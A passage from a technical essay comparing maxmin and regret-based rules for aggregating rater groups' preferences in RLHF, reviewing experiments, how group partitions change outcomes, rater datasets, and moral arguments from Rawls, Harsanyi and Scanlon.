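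On maths, sharing helps when the minority provides up to 10% of the data and hurts at 15% and 20%. That makes sense if the common traits describe the minority only roughly, because a group with enough data of its own is then better off with its own reward model. But the results are too erratic to show where sharing starts to hurt. MaxMin-RLHF does better with 1% than with 5%, and SharedRep-RLHF gets slightly worse as the minority's data increase. Differences between training runs are probably larger than the printed margins of error, which are at most 0.004 for maths.

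The comparison also covers only the minority's score. Without the majority's score, a reader can't tell which group was worse off under either method, or how much the majority lost.

### Minimum, average and adaptive aggregation

In federated training, each group keeps its data on its own computers and sends only scores to a central server, which combines them into one reward. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared four ways of combining them: taking the lowest group score, the average, the highest, or an adaptive combination that gives more weight to groups with low scores in earlier rounds.

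The adaptive weights are proportional to $e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}$, where $h_g$ is the group's past score, so a group whose past score is 0.1 lower than another's gets 2.7 times the weight. The server combines the weighted scores with a modified log-sum-exp, which behaves much like a weighted average because the weights and scores lie between 0 and 1. When the groups' scores are nearly equal, the server switches to the plain average. It measures equality with a fairness index, $1/(1+v^2)$, where $v$ is the standard deviation of the groups' scores divided by their mean. The index measures only equality, so a policy that gave every group the same low score would get the maximum value of 1.

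The experiment again used a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and survey data in which each country was a group. In one task, the model stated what share of people would choose each answer to a question, and in the other it ranked the answers. The targets in both tasks came from a small separate model that predicts each country's answers, not directly from the survey. The choice of rule made almost no difference in the first task. When the reward was based on distance from the predicted shares, the adaptive, minimum and average rules all had an average error of 0.05 and a worst-country error of 0.06. The rules differed more in the ranking task, shown here with a position-weighted measure of ranking accuracy as both the reward and the score.

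| Aggregation | Average score | Worst country's score | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | **0.61** | 0.45 | **0.95** |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Average | 0.58 | **0.47** | 0.92 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

Training on the lowest score produced the lowest worst-country score of the four, and plain averaging produced the highest. The differences are small, but they are the opposite of what maxmin is meant to achieve. In their discussion, Srewa and colleagues say the adaptive rule had the best worst-country score, at 0.61, but their table lists that figure as the average score.

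Maxmin probably did poorly in part because the server takes the minimum separately for each question, so training doesn't focus on the country with the lowest average. Taking the minimum also discards every other country's score, which makes the reward noisier.

The follow-up paper, *APPA* (2026), tested more models and a second dataset, whose groups were demographic groups within the United States. Srewa and colleagues smoothed the past scores and raised the threshold for plain averaging from 0.9 to 0.99 so that the adaptive weights stayed active longer. On the international data, the adaptive rule had higher average and worst-group scores than the minimum rule for all three models and both tasks. Its worst-group score was up to 28% higher than with averaging.

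The results on the American data were less one-sided. With the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), the minimum rule scored better on average when predicting shares, at 0.823 against 0.780. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it scored better on rankings for the worst group, at 0.294 against 0.285, but worse on average, at 0.434 against 0.499. A developer would have to care a great deal about the worst-off group to give up 0.065 on average for a gain of 0.009 in that group's score.

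These studies can't show whether maxmin or regret is the better rule, because the two are equivalent on their tasks. A model that matched a group's predicted answers exactly would score 1 for that group, so every group's optimum is 1 and its regret is 1 minus its score. The group with the lowest score therefore always has the largest absolute and relative regret.

### Regret when the reward itself may be wrong

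The closest thing to a direct comparison of maxmin and regret comes from work on a different problem. A policy trained for too long on a fitted reward model starts to exploit the model's errors, so its score keeps rising while its answers get worse. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* addresses this by considering every reward function within a certain distance of the fitted one. The maxmin rule chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward over this set, as it would over groups of raters. The regret rule minimises the largest regret, measured against the best policy for each reward function.

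To see how the rules differ, suppose two responses have fitted rewards of 1 and 0.5, and the errors in the two rewards add up to at most 1. The policy that maximises the worst-case reward gives each response half the time, even though the first has the higher fitted reward. This guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.25. The policy that minimises the largest regret gives the first response 75% of the time. Its regret is 0.375 if either response's true reward is 1 higher than its fitted reward. If the errors can add up to no more than 0.5, the regret rule always gives the first response. As the possible error grows very large, the regret rule approaches an even split.

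In training, the regret rule amounts to a bonus for high-scoring responses that the policy rarely gives. As a proxy for real quality, the paper's benchmark used scores from a separate reward model that played no part in training. The regret method reached a peak score of 1.43, compared with 1.20 for ordinary PPO and 1.27 for group relative policy optimisation, a newer standard algorithm. The worst-case reward rule reached only 0.79, so its caution lowered measured quality overall.

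This experiment is evidence that maximising a worst-case level can be far too pessimistic, but it deals with errors in the reward, not disagreement between groups. Only one of the possible reward functions is right, so a separate reward model can be used to judge the results. When groups disagree, each group's reward is right for its own members, and judging the results by the average of their scores would assume that averaging is the right way to combine them. The possible rewards in this experiment are also all close to one fitted reward, whereas groups may want opposite things.

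### The missing comparison

None of these teams trained the same model on the same conflicting groups under both maxmin and regret. Comparing results across papers doesn't replace such an experiment. For example, Ramesh and colleagues and Chidambaram and colleagues both used GlobalOpinionQA, but with different countries, models and measures.

Most of the methods are also scored by the criterion they optimise, which favours them. The maxmin papers report how well the worse-off or minority group does, Ramesh and colleagues report the largest loss, and Chidambaram and colleagues report the largest regret. The exceptions to this self-scoring are the regret measure in the simulation by Ramesh and colleagues and the separate reward model in the work on faulty rewards. As in the running example, scoring each method by its own criterion can't show which rule is better.

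A useful experiment would start with groups whose optima differ. If every group's optimum is the same number $c$, then

$$\max_g\,[c-U_g(\pi)]=c-\min_g U_g(\pi),$$

and the two rules choose the same policy, as in the federated studies. The personality data wouldn't work either, even though their optima do differ. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the opposed personalities can each get at most 3, and the third can get at most 2. The utilities of the opposed pair always add up to zero, so one of them must have a regret of at least 3 under any shared policy. A model that always chose conscientious phrases would give the three personalities 0, 0 and 2, which is the best possible result under maxmin and under both regret rules.

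Once they had suitable groups, the researchers would fit one set of group rewards and train a separate policy for each group to set the benchmarks for regret. They would then train the same base model for the same number of steps under the average, maxmin, absolute regret and relative regret objectives, repeating each run with several random seeds. It would be best to start with simulated raters whose rewards are known, because maxmin and relative regret depend on the zero point of each group's reward scale, which can't be determined from comparisons. The prompt should not include group labels, or the model could avoid the conflict by answering each group differently.

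For every trained model, the researchers should publish each group's utility and each group's optimum, measured on data that training didn't use. This is the most important step and takes the least work, and it would let anyone score every model by every rule. Repeating the runs with a minority share of 1%, 5% and 20% would show whether scarce data worsens results more under regret than under maxmin, since regret requires an estimate of the small group's optimum as well as its utility. How much the choice of rule matters outside the laboratory would still depend on how far apart real groups' optima are.

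## How the groups are drawn, and what rating data show

The distance between the groups' optima depends partly on how the groups are drawn. The running example treats group B as one column of numbers, but a real group's utility is an average over people who disagree, and that average can hide a conflict as sharp as the one between A and B. Splitting B into two groups changes the table and can change which model a rule selects, even though every rating stays the same.

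### Splitting a group

Suppose B has two halves of equal size, B1 and B2. B1 gets 40 points from S and almost nothing from the other policies. B2 gets 32 points from R and nothing from S. Averaging the two halves' utilities gives B's utilities of 2, 10, 16 and 20.

| Policy | Utilities (A, B1, B2) | Lowest utility, B whole | B split | Largest absolute regret, B whole | B split | Largest relative regret, B whole | B split |
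|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100, 0, 4 | 2 | 0 | **18** | 40 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Q | 70, 4, 16 | 10 | **4** | 30 | **36** | **0.50** | **0.90** |
| R | 40, 0, 32 | 16 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| S | 18, 40, 0 | **18** | 0 | 82 | 82 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Maxmin now selects Q instead of S, because S gives B2 nothing. Absolute regret now selects Q instead of P. Relative regret still selects Q, though Q's score worsens from 0.50 to 0.90. No split can improve any policy's score under any of the three rules.

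Splitting a group into parts can lower the worst utility but never raise it. Suppose group $g$ consists of parts $h$ with shares $\lambda_h$ that add up to 1, so that $U_g(\pi)=\sum_h\lambda_hU_h(\pi)$. An average is never below its smallest term, so at least one part has a utility no higher than the whole group's.

For absolute regret, the policy that is best for the whole group need not be best for each part, so $U_g^*\le\sum_h\lambda_hU_h^*$. (In the example, B's optimum is 20, while its halves' optima average 36.) Subtracting the group's utility from both sides gives

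$$U_g^*-U_g(\pi)\;\le\;\sum_h\lambda_h\big[U_h^*-U_h(\pi)\big]\;\le\;\max_h\big[U_h^*-U_h(\pi)\big].$$

For relative regret, compare the share of its optimum that each group gets. If no utility is negative and every optimum is positive,

$$\frac{U_g(\pi)}{U_g^*}\;\ge\;\frac{\sum_h\lambda_hU_h(\pi)}{\sum_h\lambda_hU_h^*}\;\ge\;\min_h\frac{U_h(\pi)}{U_h^*}.$$

The first step replaces the denominator with one at least as large. The second holds because the middle fraction is an average of the parts' shares, weighted by $\lambda_hU_h^*$. So at least one part gets a share of its optimum no larger than the whole group's share, and its relative regret is at least as large as the group's.

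The proof needs non-negative utilities, because without them relative regret can fall when a group is split. Suppose three policies give one half of a group −1, 10 and −8 points, and the other half −1, −8 and 10. The averages are −1, 1 and 1, so under the first policy the whole group's relative regret is 2, but each half's is only 1.1. Range-normalised regret can fall after a split even with non-negative utilities. If the policies instead give one half 5, 10 and 0 points, and the other half 5, 2 and 10, the averages are 5, 6 and 5. Under the first policy, the whole group's range-normalised regret is then 1, but neither half's is more than 0.63.

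Published worst-group figures are comparable only if the groups are the same. A developer who divides raters into 30 groups will usually report a worse result than one who divides them into five, even if the model is the same.

Splitting a group doesn't necessarily help it, either. When splitting B changes the maxmin choice from S to Q, B2 rises from 0 to 16 points, but B1 falls from 40 to 4 and B's average drops from 20 to 10. Group A gains the most, rising from 18 to 70.

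If the parts are exact copies of the whole, every inequality above becomes an equality, and all three rules give the same scores as before. This is an instance of Milnor's column duplication. Copying a group can, however, change the choice made by an equal-weight average. Four copies of B move that choice to Q, as before, and six move it to S. If groups are weighted by size, no split can change the average. Weighting by size only partly protects the rule that puts 20% of the weight on the average and 80% on the worst-off group, because splitting B into B1 and B2 still moves its choice from R to Q.

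### One rater per group

None of the worst-case rules limits how finely raters can be split, so splitting can continue until each rater is a group of one. Suppose 999 raters get 100 points from P and 60 from S, while one rater gets 1 from P and 2 from S. Maxmin chooses S, which gives the lone rater one more point than P does and each of the other 999 raters 40 fewer. Relative regret also chooses S, because P gives the lone rater 50% less than their best score of 2, while S gives the others only 40% less than their best score of 100. Absolute regret chooses P, but it would choose S if the lone rater got 0 from P and 50 from S.

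Even someone who would accept that trade for a person in real need has reason to doubt the estimates. Each person's utility is estimated from only a few dozen answers, so the estimates are noisy, and the lowest of a thousand may well belong to someone who misread the scale or clicked through without looking.

Removing careless raters takes judgment. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked people how harmful they found AI-generated images, and included five harmless ones, such as a photo of an Irish dog, to catch inattentive raters. They also flagged people who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times in about 55 images. That flag catches people who press the same button every time, but also people who are hard to offend, so reviewers read each flagged rater's answers and comments before deciding whether to remove that rater. This step seems hard to automate. Omar,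 Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALTRA-TEST* that you can't tell a minority view from noise using diverse labels alone.

### Groups by background

The images come from DIVE, a dataset that Rastogi and colleagues designed to compare raters with different backgrounds. They recruited 637 people in the United States and Britain, about 20 for each of 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. Each person rated roughly 50 of 1,000 pairs of prompts and images on a five-point scale. They scored agreement between raters so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. To measure how united a group was, they divided its members' agreement with each other by their agreement with outsiders. A ratio above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders.

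| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ (18–27) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.04 |
| Black | 0.26 | 0.23 | **1.12** |
| GenZ and Black | 0.33 | 0.24 | **1.38** |
| Millennial and Black | 0.31 | 0.24 | **1.29** |
| GenX (44 and over) | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| GenX and East Asian | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| GenX and Latinx | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.83 |

Of the 41 single attributes and pairs, only the three with ratios in bold remain statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. GenZ raters as a whole are hardly more united than a random set of people, but Black GenZ raters clearly are. The two GenX pairs suggest, though, that adding an attribute doesn't always produce a more united group. The labels may explain part of this, since the "East Asian" category combines people who registered as East Asian with people who registered as Middle Eastern.

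Even the most united group, with an internal agreement of 0.33, is far from sharing one utility function. A developer who compares only group averages can miss such disagreement. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of an online comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness on a five-point scale. The men's and women's averages were identical, but the men all chose the second or third point, while two of the women chose the lowest and one chose the highest.

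The differences between DIVE's broad groups are mostly small. The chance that a woman rates an image as more harmful to herself than a man does is 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. It is 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for GenZ compared with GenX. The gaps matter more for particular images. Of the 450 images on bias, simulated five-person panels of Black, Latinx and South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 as unsafe that panels of everyone else would probably have passed. These figures probably overstate disagreement about ordinary content, because Rastogi and colleagues favoured images that trained safety raters had already disagreed about.

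Omar and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace one of the human raters. This matters for training because developers increasingly use models to supply the ratings. They used DICES-350, in which 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They repeatedly drew three human ratings per conversation, replaced one with the model's, and compared agreement before and after. A model passed if the test showed, at the 5% significance level, that the swap increased disagreement by less than 10%.

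Four models passed when raters were drawn from the whole pool: Google's Gemma-3-12B and Gemini-3.1 Pro, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. Omar and colleagues then repeated the test within 13 groups based on age, education, gender or race, with 7 to 75 raters each. Only Gemma passed in every group. Gemini and Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx raters, and Luna failed in that group and two others.

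A developer who looked only at the pool would have treated the four models as equally acceptable, so the group tests are useful as a warning. They are weak evidence that three of the models misjudge Latinx users in general:

- All the failures were narrow. A sound model with a 95% chance of passing each test would pass 13 independent tests only 51% of the time. These groups overlap, so the true figure would be higher, but some failures are to be expected.
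- The test is stricter for groups that agree more, because the permitted loss is a tenth of their disagreement. Latinx raters had the highest agreement of any group, at 0.25, so the model could lower it by at most 0.075. White raters had the lowest, at 0.14, which allowed a drop of 0.086.
- Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, and eight of the 13 groups fall short of that.
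- The test resamples conversations, not people. It can measure precisely how a model compares with these 22 raters without showing how it would compare with another 22.

### Groups by behaviour

A developer can also ignore backgrounds and group people by how they rate, as the clustering steps in several training methods do. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 348 people who had labelled 3,260 English tweets as sexist or not. It described each person by three numbers: how often they labelled a tweet sexist, how often they agreed with the majority, and how evenly they divided their answers between the two labels. The k-means clustering algorithm then sorted the raters into three groups: 75 people who labelled 22% of tweets sexist on average, 224 who averaged 44%, and 49 who averaged 64%.

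The clusters had no significant association with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. The strongest association, with ethnicity, had a Cramér's V of 0.13 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). A developer who protected men and women as separate groups would have missed this division. However, Mohammadi and colleagues tested one variable at a time, and the groups in DIVE whose members agreed most were defined by combinations of variables.

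The clusters also may not be groups in the sense a worst-case rule needs. Two people might rank every tweet in the same order and differ only in how sexist a tweet has to be before they say yes. They would be in different clusters, yet they would agree on every pairwise comparison, and neither would lose anything from a model trained on the other's comparisons. Part of the difference in yes rates may also come from which tweets people saw, because each batch of about 57 tweets went to six people who labelled nothing else. For someone who says yes 40% of the time, chance adds a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, which is too small to explain the gaps between the clusters but large enough to put some people in the wrong one.

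Mohammadi and colleagues also chose the number of clusters. For the 390 people who labelled Spanish tweets, a common measure of how well clusters separate was higher for two clusters (0.47) than for three (0.35). They chose three because the two-cluster version grouped people who said yes to 7% of tweets with people who said yes to 89%. That's a sensible reason, but it assumes that the yes rate is what matters. When they clustered the Spanish raters again without the yes rate, the three new clusters barely resembled the old ones, with a similarity of 0.14 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 is what chance would give. The English clusters changed less, with a similarity of 0.71.

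After forming the clusters, a developer has to estimate what the raters in each one want, sometimes from very little data. In the English test set, the low-yes cluster had raters on 228 tweets, and on 171 of those its majority label came from one person. Training can also exaggerate the differences. Mohammadi and colleagues used DPO to train a separate language model for each cluster on tweets where the clusters disagreed. The low-yes cluster's model said yes to 1.5% of tweets, while its raters averaged 21.5%, and the high-yes cluster's model said yes to 95%, while its raters averaged 64%. Adding examples on which the clusters agreed brought the rates back to 23% and 55%. A developer who used the extreme models as benchmarks for regret would greatly overestimate how far apart the groups are.

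### Divisions that the responses hide

Ratings can show a disagreement only if the responses being rated differ on the point in dispute. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes to a chatbot about a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If raters see only secular answers, both groups will choose based on qualities such as length or warmth, and they will look like one group.

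Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. Most sets included answers written to reflect opposite values, either traditional versus secular or physical and economic security versus self-expression. People within each country differed widely on both dimensions, so treating each country as one group would hide much of that variation. But the scores formed a single hump around the middle, not separate peaks. K-means would divide these scores into three clusters just as it would if there were three real groups, and people just on either side of a boundary would have nearly identical scores.

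The answers of 21 language models to the same prompts were much more alike. In English, they matched the values of only 41% of people. Four answers sampled in the usual way included a traditional one 15% of the time. When the researchers asked a model for four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

They used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries, with raters balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses. Ten people are enough to detect a split but too few to measure it within narrow groups, since dividing them by two genders and three age bands leaves fewer than two per group on average.

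Missing responses affect maxmin and regret differently. If B's favourite kind of answer never appears in the data, B's estimated optimum is too low, and both regret rules will understate B's loss. Maxmin doesn't use the optimum, but it too is limited to the policies that were trained.

### Who draws the lines

Whoever writes the recruitment form largely decides the demographic groups. DIVE has two genders because recruiting enough people of other genders for every combination wasn't feasible, and its ethnic groups follow the categories of Prolific, the platform that supplied the raters. The advantage of demographic groups is that outsiders can understand and challenge them, whereas hardly anyone can speak for a group labelled only "cluster 1". For example, a regulator or a community organisation can ask how a model serves Latinx users.

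With clustering, the analyst decides how to group raters by choosing the features and the number of clusters. Clustering can find divisions not covered by any form, but the groups' meaning is unclear and their membership may change when new ratings arrive.

Groups can overlap, so that one person belongs to several. A worst-case rule then takes the minimum or maximum over a longer list of groups. An average over groups would be harder to defend, because it would count a person once for every group they belong to. Whoever writes the list still decides which groups the rule protects.

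Brodkey and colleagues are unusually open about how they chose their groups. They set aside about a tenth of the coffee ratings to help them choose, then kept the list fixed while they trained and tested on the rest. They wanted some groups with unusual tastes and some with ordinary ones, and they disclose that they had seen the data before. Their six groups are the whole population and five others defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Each is reasonable, but so are many others, and for any given policy, adding a seventh group could only raise the worst-group distortion or leave it unchanged.

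Their second study used a fixed rule to choose the groups. A language model played 16 personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The worst group's distortion averaged 1.07 with their algorithm and 1.36 with Nash learning, a larger gap than for coffee. The algorithm's advantage therefore doesn't seem to depend on hand-picked groups, although the raters were simulated.

In none of these studies did the raters themselves decide which groups should count.

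### Safeguards

To protect against outliers, groups should have a minimum size, counted in people as well as ratings. Omar and colleagues' test needs at least three ratings per item from each group and works well with about 100 items. Three people could meet that requirement, but they are too few to represent a population. Occhipinti and colleagues classified 971 raters by gender, age, race and education. These attributes have 144 possible combinations, with fewer than seven people in each on average, so the researchers dropped sparse categories and never combined more than two attributes.

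Groups that are too small to qualify go unmeasured, so a worst-case rule can't protect them. Merging them into larger groups brings back the averaging that the rule is supposed to prevent. It's better to recruit more of their members, as Rastogi and colleagues did by recruiting about the same number of raters for each of their 30 combinations. If that isn't possible, the developer should at least publish which groups weren't measured.

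Simulated raters are a poor substitute for real ones. Occhipinti and colleagues told language models to answer as members of particular groups, and found that this tended to move the instruction-tuned models' ratings closer to those of real majority groups and further from those of minorities. Rastogi and colleagues had more encouraging results with a small model, whose correlation with human ratings rose from 0.02 to 0.23 when the prompt described the rater. But in the prompts they print, they explain which end of the scale means harmful only when they also describe the rater, and that explanation alone might account for the gain.

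A developer could also set a minimum size without naming any groups, by maximising the average utility of the worst-off quarter of raters. This is the same as maxmin over every group that contains at least a quarter of the raters. If half the raters are in A and a quarter in each of B1 and B2, this rule picks Q. If it used the worst-off half instead, it would pick R. One careless person among a thousand makes up only 1/250 of the worst-off quarter, instead of deciding the outcome alone. But the rule requires a utility estimate for every rater, and raters whose utilities are underestimated will be over-represented in the worst-off quarter.

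Fixing the groups in advance also guards against misleading searches after training. Checking enough groups will turn up one that the model seems to serve badly, and someone who wants the model to look fair can search for groups that it serves well. But a list written before anyone sees the ratings may miss the division that matters, as gender and age did for the sexism labels. Brodkey and colleagues offer a good compromise, which is to explore one part of the data, write down the groups, and test them on the part that nobody has used. Decisions about individual groups also need a statistical correction for the number of tests.

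Finally, developers should report results under several partitions. The table shows the choice each rule produces for the same raters, again with half in A and a quarter in each part of B.

| How the raters are divided | Maxmin utility | Absolute regret | Relative regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | P | P | P |
| A, B | S | P | Q |
| A, B1, B2 | Q | Q | Q |
| A with B1, B2 alone | R | Q | Q |
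| A with B2, B1 alone | S | Q | S |

Maxmin picks each of the four policies under at least one partition. The regret rules vary less here and pick Q most often, which gives a developer some reason to prefer Q if no partition is clearly right. A table like this also makes it harder to choose the groups to suit a preferred answer. For example, a developer who wanted to release R under maxmin would have to explain why B1 belongs with A.

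## Moral arguments for each rule and what people choose

Which group has the stronger claim is a moral question, so the answer would still depend on the rule even if everyone agreed on the groups and a developer could measure their utilities perfectly. Policy Q gives group A 70 of a possible 100 points and group B 10 of a possible 20. B has the stronger claim under maxmin because it has fewer points. A has the stronger claim under absolute regret because it gave up 30 points and B only 10. B has the stronger claim under relative regret because it lost half of its optimum and A less than a third.

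### Priority for the worst-off

The best-known moral defence of maxmin is Rawls's difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. Rawls argued that people behind the veil of ignorance would choose it, since any of them might turn out to be the worst-off. T. M. Scanlon, in an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), lists three features of the situation that Rawls thought made such caution rational: people have no basis for estimating probabilities, some outcomes would be unacceptable, and the minimum that maxmin guarantees is good enough that gains above it matter little.

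The running example has at most one of these features. A developer can count the raters, so they know the chance of belonging to each group. The guaranteed minimum of 18 points isn't enough to make A's members indifferent to the 100 they could have had. The second feature might apply if 2 points meant something like dangerous medical advice.

Harsanyi thought the difference principle had unacceptable results. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975), he imagines a doctor with two pneumonia patients and enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer even if treated. Under the difference principle, the doctor must treat the cancer patient, who is worse off, although the drug would do the other patient far more good.

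Harsanyi was most disturbed that this priority is absolute. If one policy gives group A 100 points and group B 17.9, and another gives both 18, maxmin picks the second, even though A loses 82 points and B gains only 0.1.

Rawls accepted such implications. He thought that sacrificing the worst-off for a greater total treats them merely as a means to other people's ends. Harsanyi replied that refusing someone a resource is not the same as using them. He added that even if it were, denying A something vital for B's trivial gain would be a worse case of using someone.

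Rawls also replied that maximin was "a macro not a micro principle", never meant for a doctor choosing between patients. Harsanyi answered that the same problem arises when a country divides medical staff among hundreds of thousands of patients. Neither position supports applying maxmin to chatbot answers, since Rawls's reply probably excludes them and Harsanyi's implies that the principle gives bad results at any scale.

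Rawls meant his principle for the basic structure of society, and *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* (2024) notes that scholars disagree about whether that includes private companies. The principle also distributes primary goods, such as income and opportunities, which people need whatever their aims in life. In his essay in Sen and Williams, Rawls says that a person's share of these goods is not meant to measure psychological well-being. Maxmin over reward scores, which record how much people like an answer, therefore has the same form as Rawls's principle but lacks his justification.

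A version closer to Rawls would compare groups by something all users need, such as correct answers in their own language. This would also ease the measurement problem, because a figure like "60% of questions answered correctly" has the same zero and unit for every group. But this measure would not cover questions where the groups disagree about what a good answer is, which are the reason for having separate group rewards.

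Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals and that neither made a technical mistake. Harsanyi gave everyone an equal chance of being anyone, which expresses an ideal of impersonality. Rawls left probabilities out to express autonomy and reciprocity. If Moehler is right, decision theory alone can't settle the dispute. Harsanyi was willing to use maximin as an approximation for practical tasks such as setting tax rates, partly because it depends less on detailed comparisons between people.

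### Complaints and expensive tastes

Under absolute regret, a group's complaint is as large as what it gives up. Kitagawa and colleagues connect this idea to a United Nations goal of reducing inequalities that undermine people's potential. To measure how unequally a policy spreads regret, they adapt an index from the economist Anthony Atkinson. In their mentoring example, with a power of 2, the index is 0.36 if the planner mentors everyone, meaning the planner would accept 36% higher average regret if both groups shared it equally. Mentoring 88% lowers the index to 0.08.

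Groups with equal regret can still fulfill different shares of their potential. In the running example, the best mixture under absolute regret leaves each group 14.2 points below its optimum, so A gets 86% of its optimum and B gets 29%.

Scanlon holds that a principle is wrong if someone could reasonably reject it, given that everyone is looking for principles they can all accept. In his view, the strength of a person's complaint depends on both how bad their position is and how much better it would be under the alternative. Maxmin depends only on the first, and absolute regret only on the second. Under Q, A has lost three times as many points as B, but B is much worse off, so on Scanlon's account B could still have the stronger complaint.

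Scanlon also weighs each complaint against the complaints others would have about the alternative. B's regret under P is 18 because B would get 20 points under S. But A would lose 82 points under S, so A could object to S far more strongly than B can object to P. B could more realistically demand a move from P to Q, which would raise its score by 8 points and lower A's by 30. Measuring every group against its own optimum therefore overstates complaints whenever that optimum would be terrible for someone else. But Scanlon was comparing individuals, and he left open how much the number of people on each side should count.

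Another objection concerns expensive tastes. Rawls imagined one person who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans, and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Making them equally satisfied would require giving the second person more. Rawls thought this unfair to people who had adjusted their tastes to what they could reasonably expect, and he denied that wanting something strongly gives a person, by itself, a claim on others.

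Suppose A's members care enormously that every answer use their preferred political vocabulary. This produces large reward gaps, which raise A's optimum, so the absolute-regret rule gives them P. Maxmin has a similar weakness, because a hard-to-please group scores every answer low and so gets priority as the worst-off.

Harsanyi argued the opposite in the same volume. He thought society should give more priority to intensely felt desires, and that taking large risks for something is good evidence of how much it matters to a person. His example is someone who risked their life to escape a despotic government that had barred them from university. Rawls set special medical needs aside as a separate problem.

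The two positions are easier to reconcile if strong feelings sometimes reflect a need and sometimes only a taste. A blind user may feel strongly that answers should work with a screen reader, and someone else may feel just as strongly about ornate prose. Their comparisons would look equally intense, so a developer who wants to give less weight to tastes than to needs has to ask raters for their reasons.

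### Equal proportional concessions

Under relative regret, every group gives up a similar fraction of its best result. If the developer can mix policies, both groups in the running example get 60% of their optimum. The moral argument is reciprocity, as in the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution, because neither side concedes more than the other by its own measure. A group also gains no advantage from having more intense preferences, since only fractions count.

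For the same reason, a group with little at stake counts as much as one with a lot. Suppose A's points reflect the accuracy of medical answers, while B's reflect whether the model uses British or American spelling. If B's utilities were a hundred times smaller, the rule would still choose Q over P, and A would lose 30 points so that B could gain 0.08. Harsanyi's objection to maxmin therefore also applies to relative regret.

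The objection assumes someone knows that B has less at stake, and comparisons alone can't establish that. Giving each group equal standing is a reasonable default when nobody knows, but it is hard to defend when there is good outside evidence about the stakes, as there would be with medicine and spelling.

Fractions also need a zero point, and bargaining theory suggests using what each side would have without an agreement. Suppose A's members already have another model worth 50 points to them, while B's members have nothing. Equal concessions measured from those starting points give A 73 points and B 9.2, instead of 60 and 12. A gets more because it needs the new model less. Real negotiations may turn out that way, but that isn't a good reason to serve B worse. It is fairer to set zero at the value of a useless response than at the value of each group's alternatives.

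### Preferences about other people

All the rules so far count every preference, including preferences about what happens to others. In their introduction, Sen and Williams describe a man who doesn't want to read a certain book but wants even more strongly that a particular woman not read it. They question whether the strength of his second desire makes it morally more important, since it concerns what she reads. Harsanyi, although a utilitarian, excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility. Rawls gave no weight to desires to restrict other people's basic liberties, however many people share them.

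Hostile preferences are a particular problem for regret rules because they can set a group's benchmark. Adding policy T, which gives B 60 points and A none, moved the choice from P to Q under absolute regret and from Q to R under relative regret. Suppose B likes T because it refuses to discuss A's religion. Then A loses 30 points under either rule, and B gains 8 under one and 6 under the other, because B would enjoy seeing A silenced. The developer should exclude T from the options, since a wish like that shouldn't set a benchmark.

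Hostility can also affect the ratings of policies that stay on the menu. Suppose B's members would value P at 15 points for what it does for them, but subtract 13 because it serves A so well. Without that deduction, B's relative regret under P is 0.25. The rule then picks P, because A's relative regret under Q is 0.30.

One partial remedy is to measure a group's utility only on prompts that its own members would send, so that B's opinion of the answers A gets about A's own religion would not count. But people have a legitimate interest in some answers given to others, such as lies about themselves or instructions for building a bomb. Deciding which interests are legitimate takes moral argument. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory theory of this would be a major step forward, but did not claim to have one.

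Rawls put equal basic liberties ahead of the difference principle, so that no economic gain could justify giving them up. A developer can do something similar by removing any policy that violates certain rights or safety limits, then applying the chosen rule to the rest. There are two good reasons to impose the limits first. People harmed by an answer may not be raters, in which case no column of the table represents them. And if a safety violation only lowered a policy's score, a group with strong enough preferences could outweigh it.

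Sen proved that protecting even a minimal set of individual rights can conflict with choosing what everyone prefers, so the limits in this approach may rule out a policy that every group of raters likes best. That seems acceptable when the limits protect people outside the groups, but harder to justify when they protect only the raters.

### The highest average with a floor

A developer can also maximise the average while guaranteeing every group a minimum. In the running example with equal weights, this rule selects P if the minimum is 2 points or less, Q if it is above 2 and up to 10, R up to 16, and S up to 18, which is the most any single policy can guarantee. If the minimum is instead a share of each group's optimum, the rule selects Q for any share above 10% and up to 50%.

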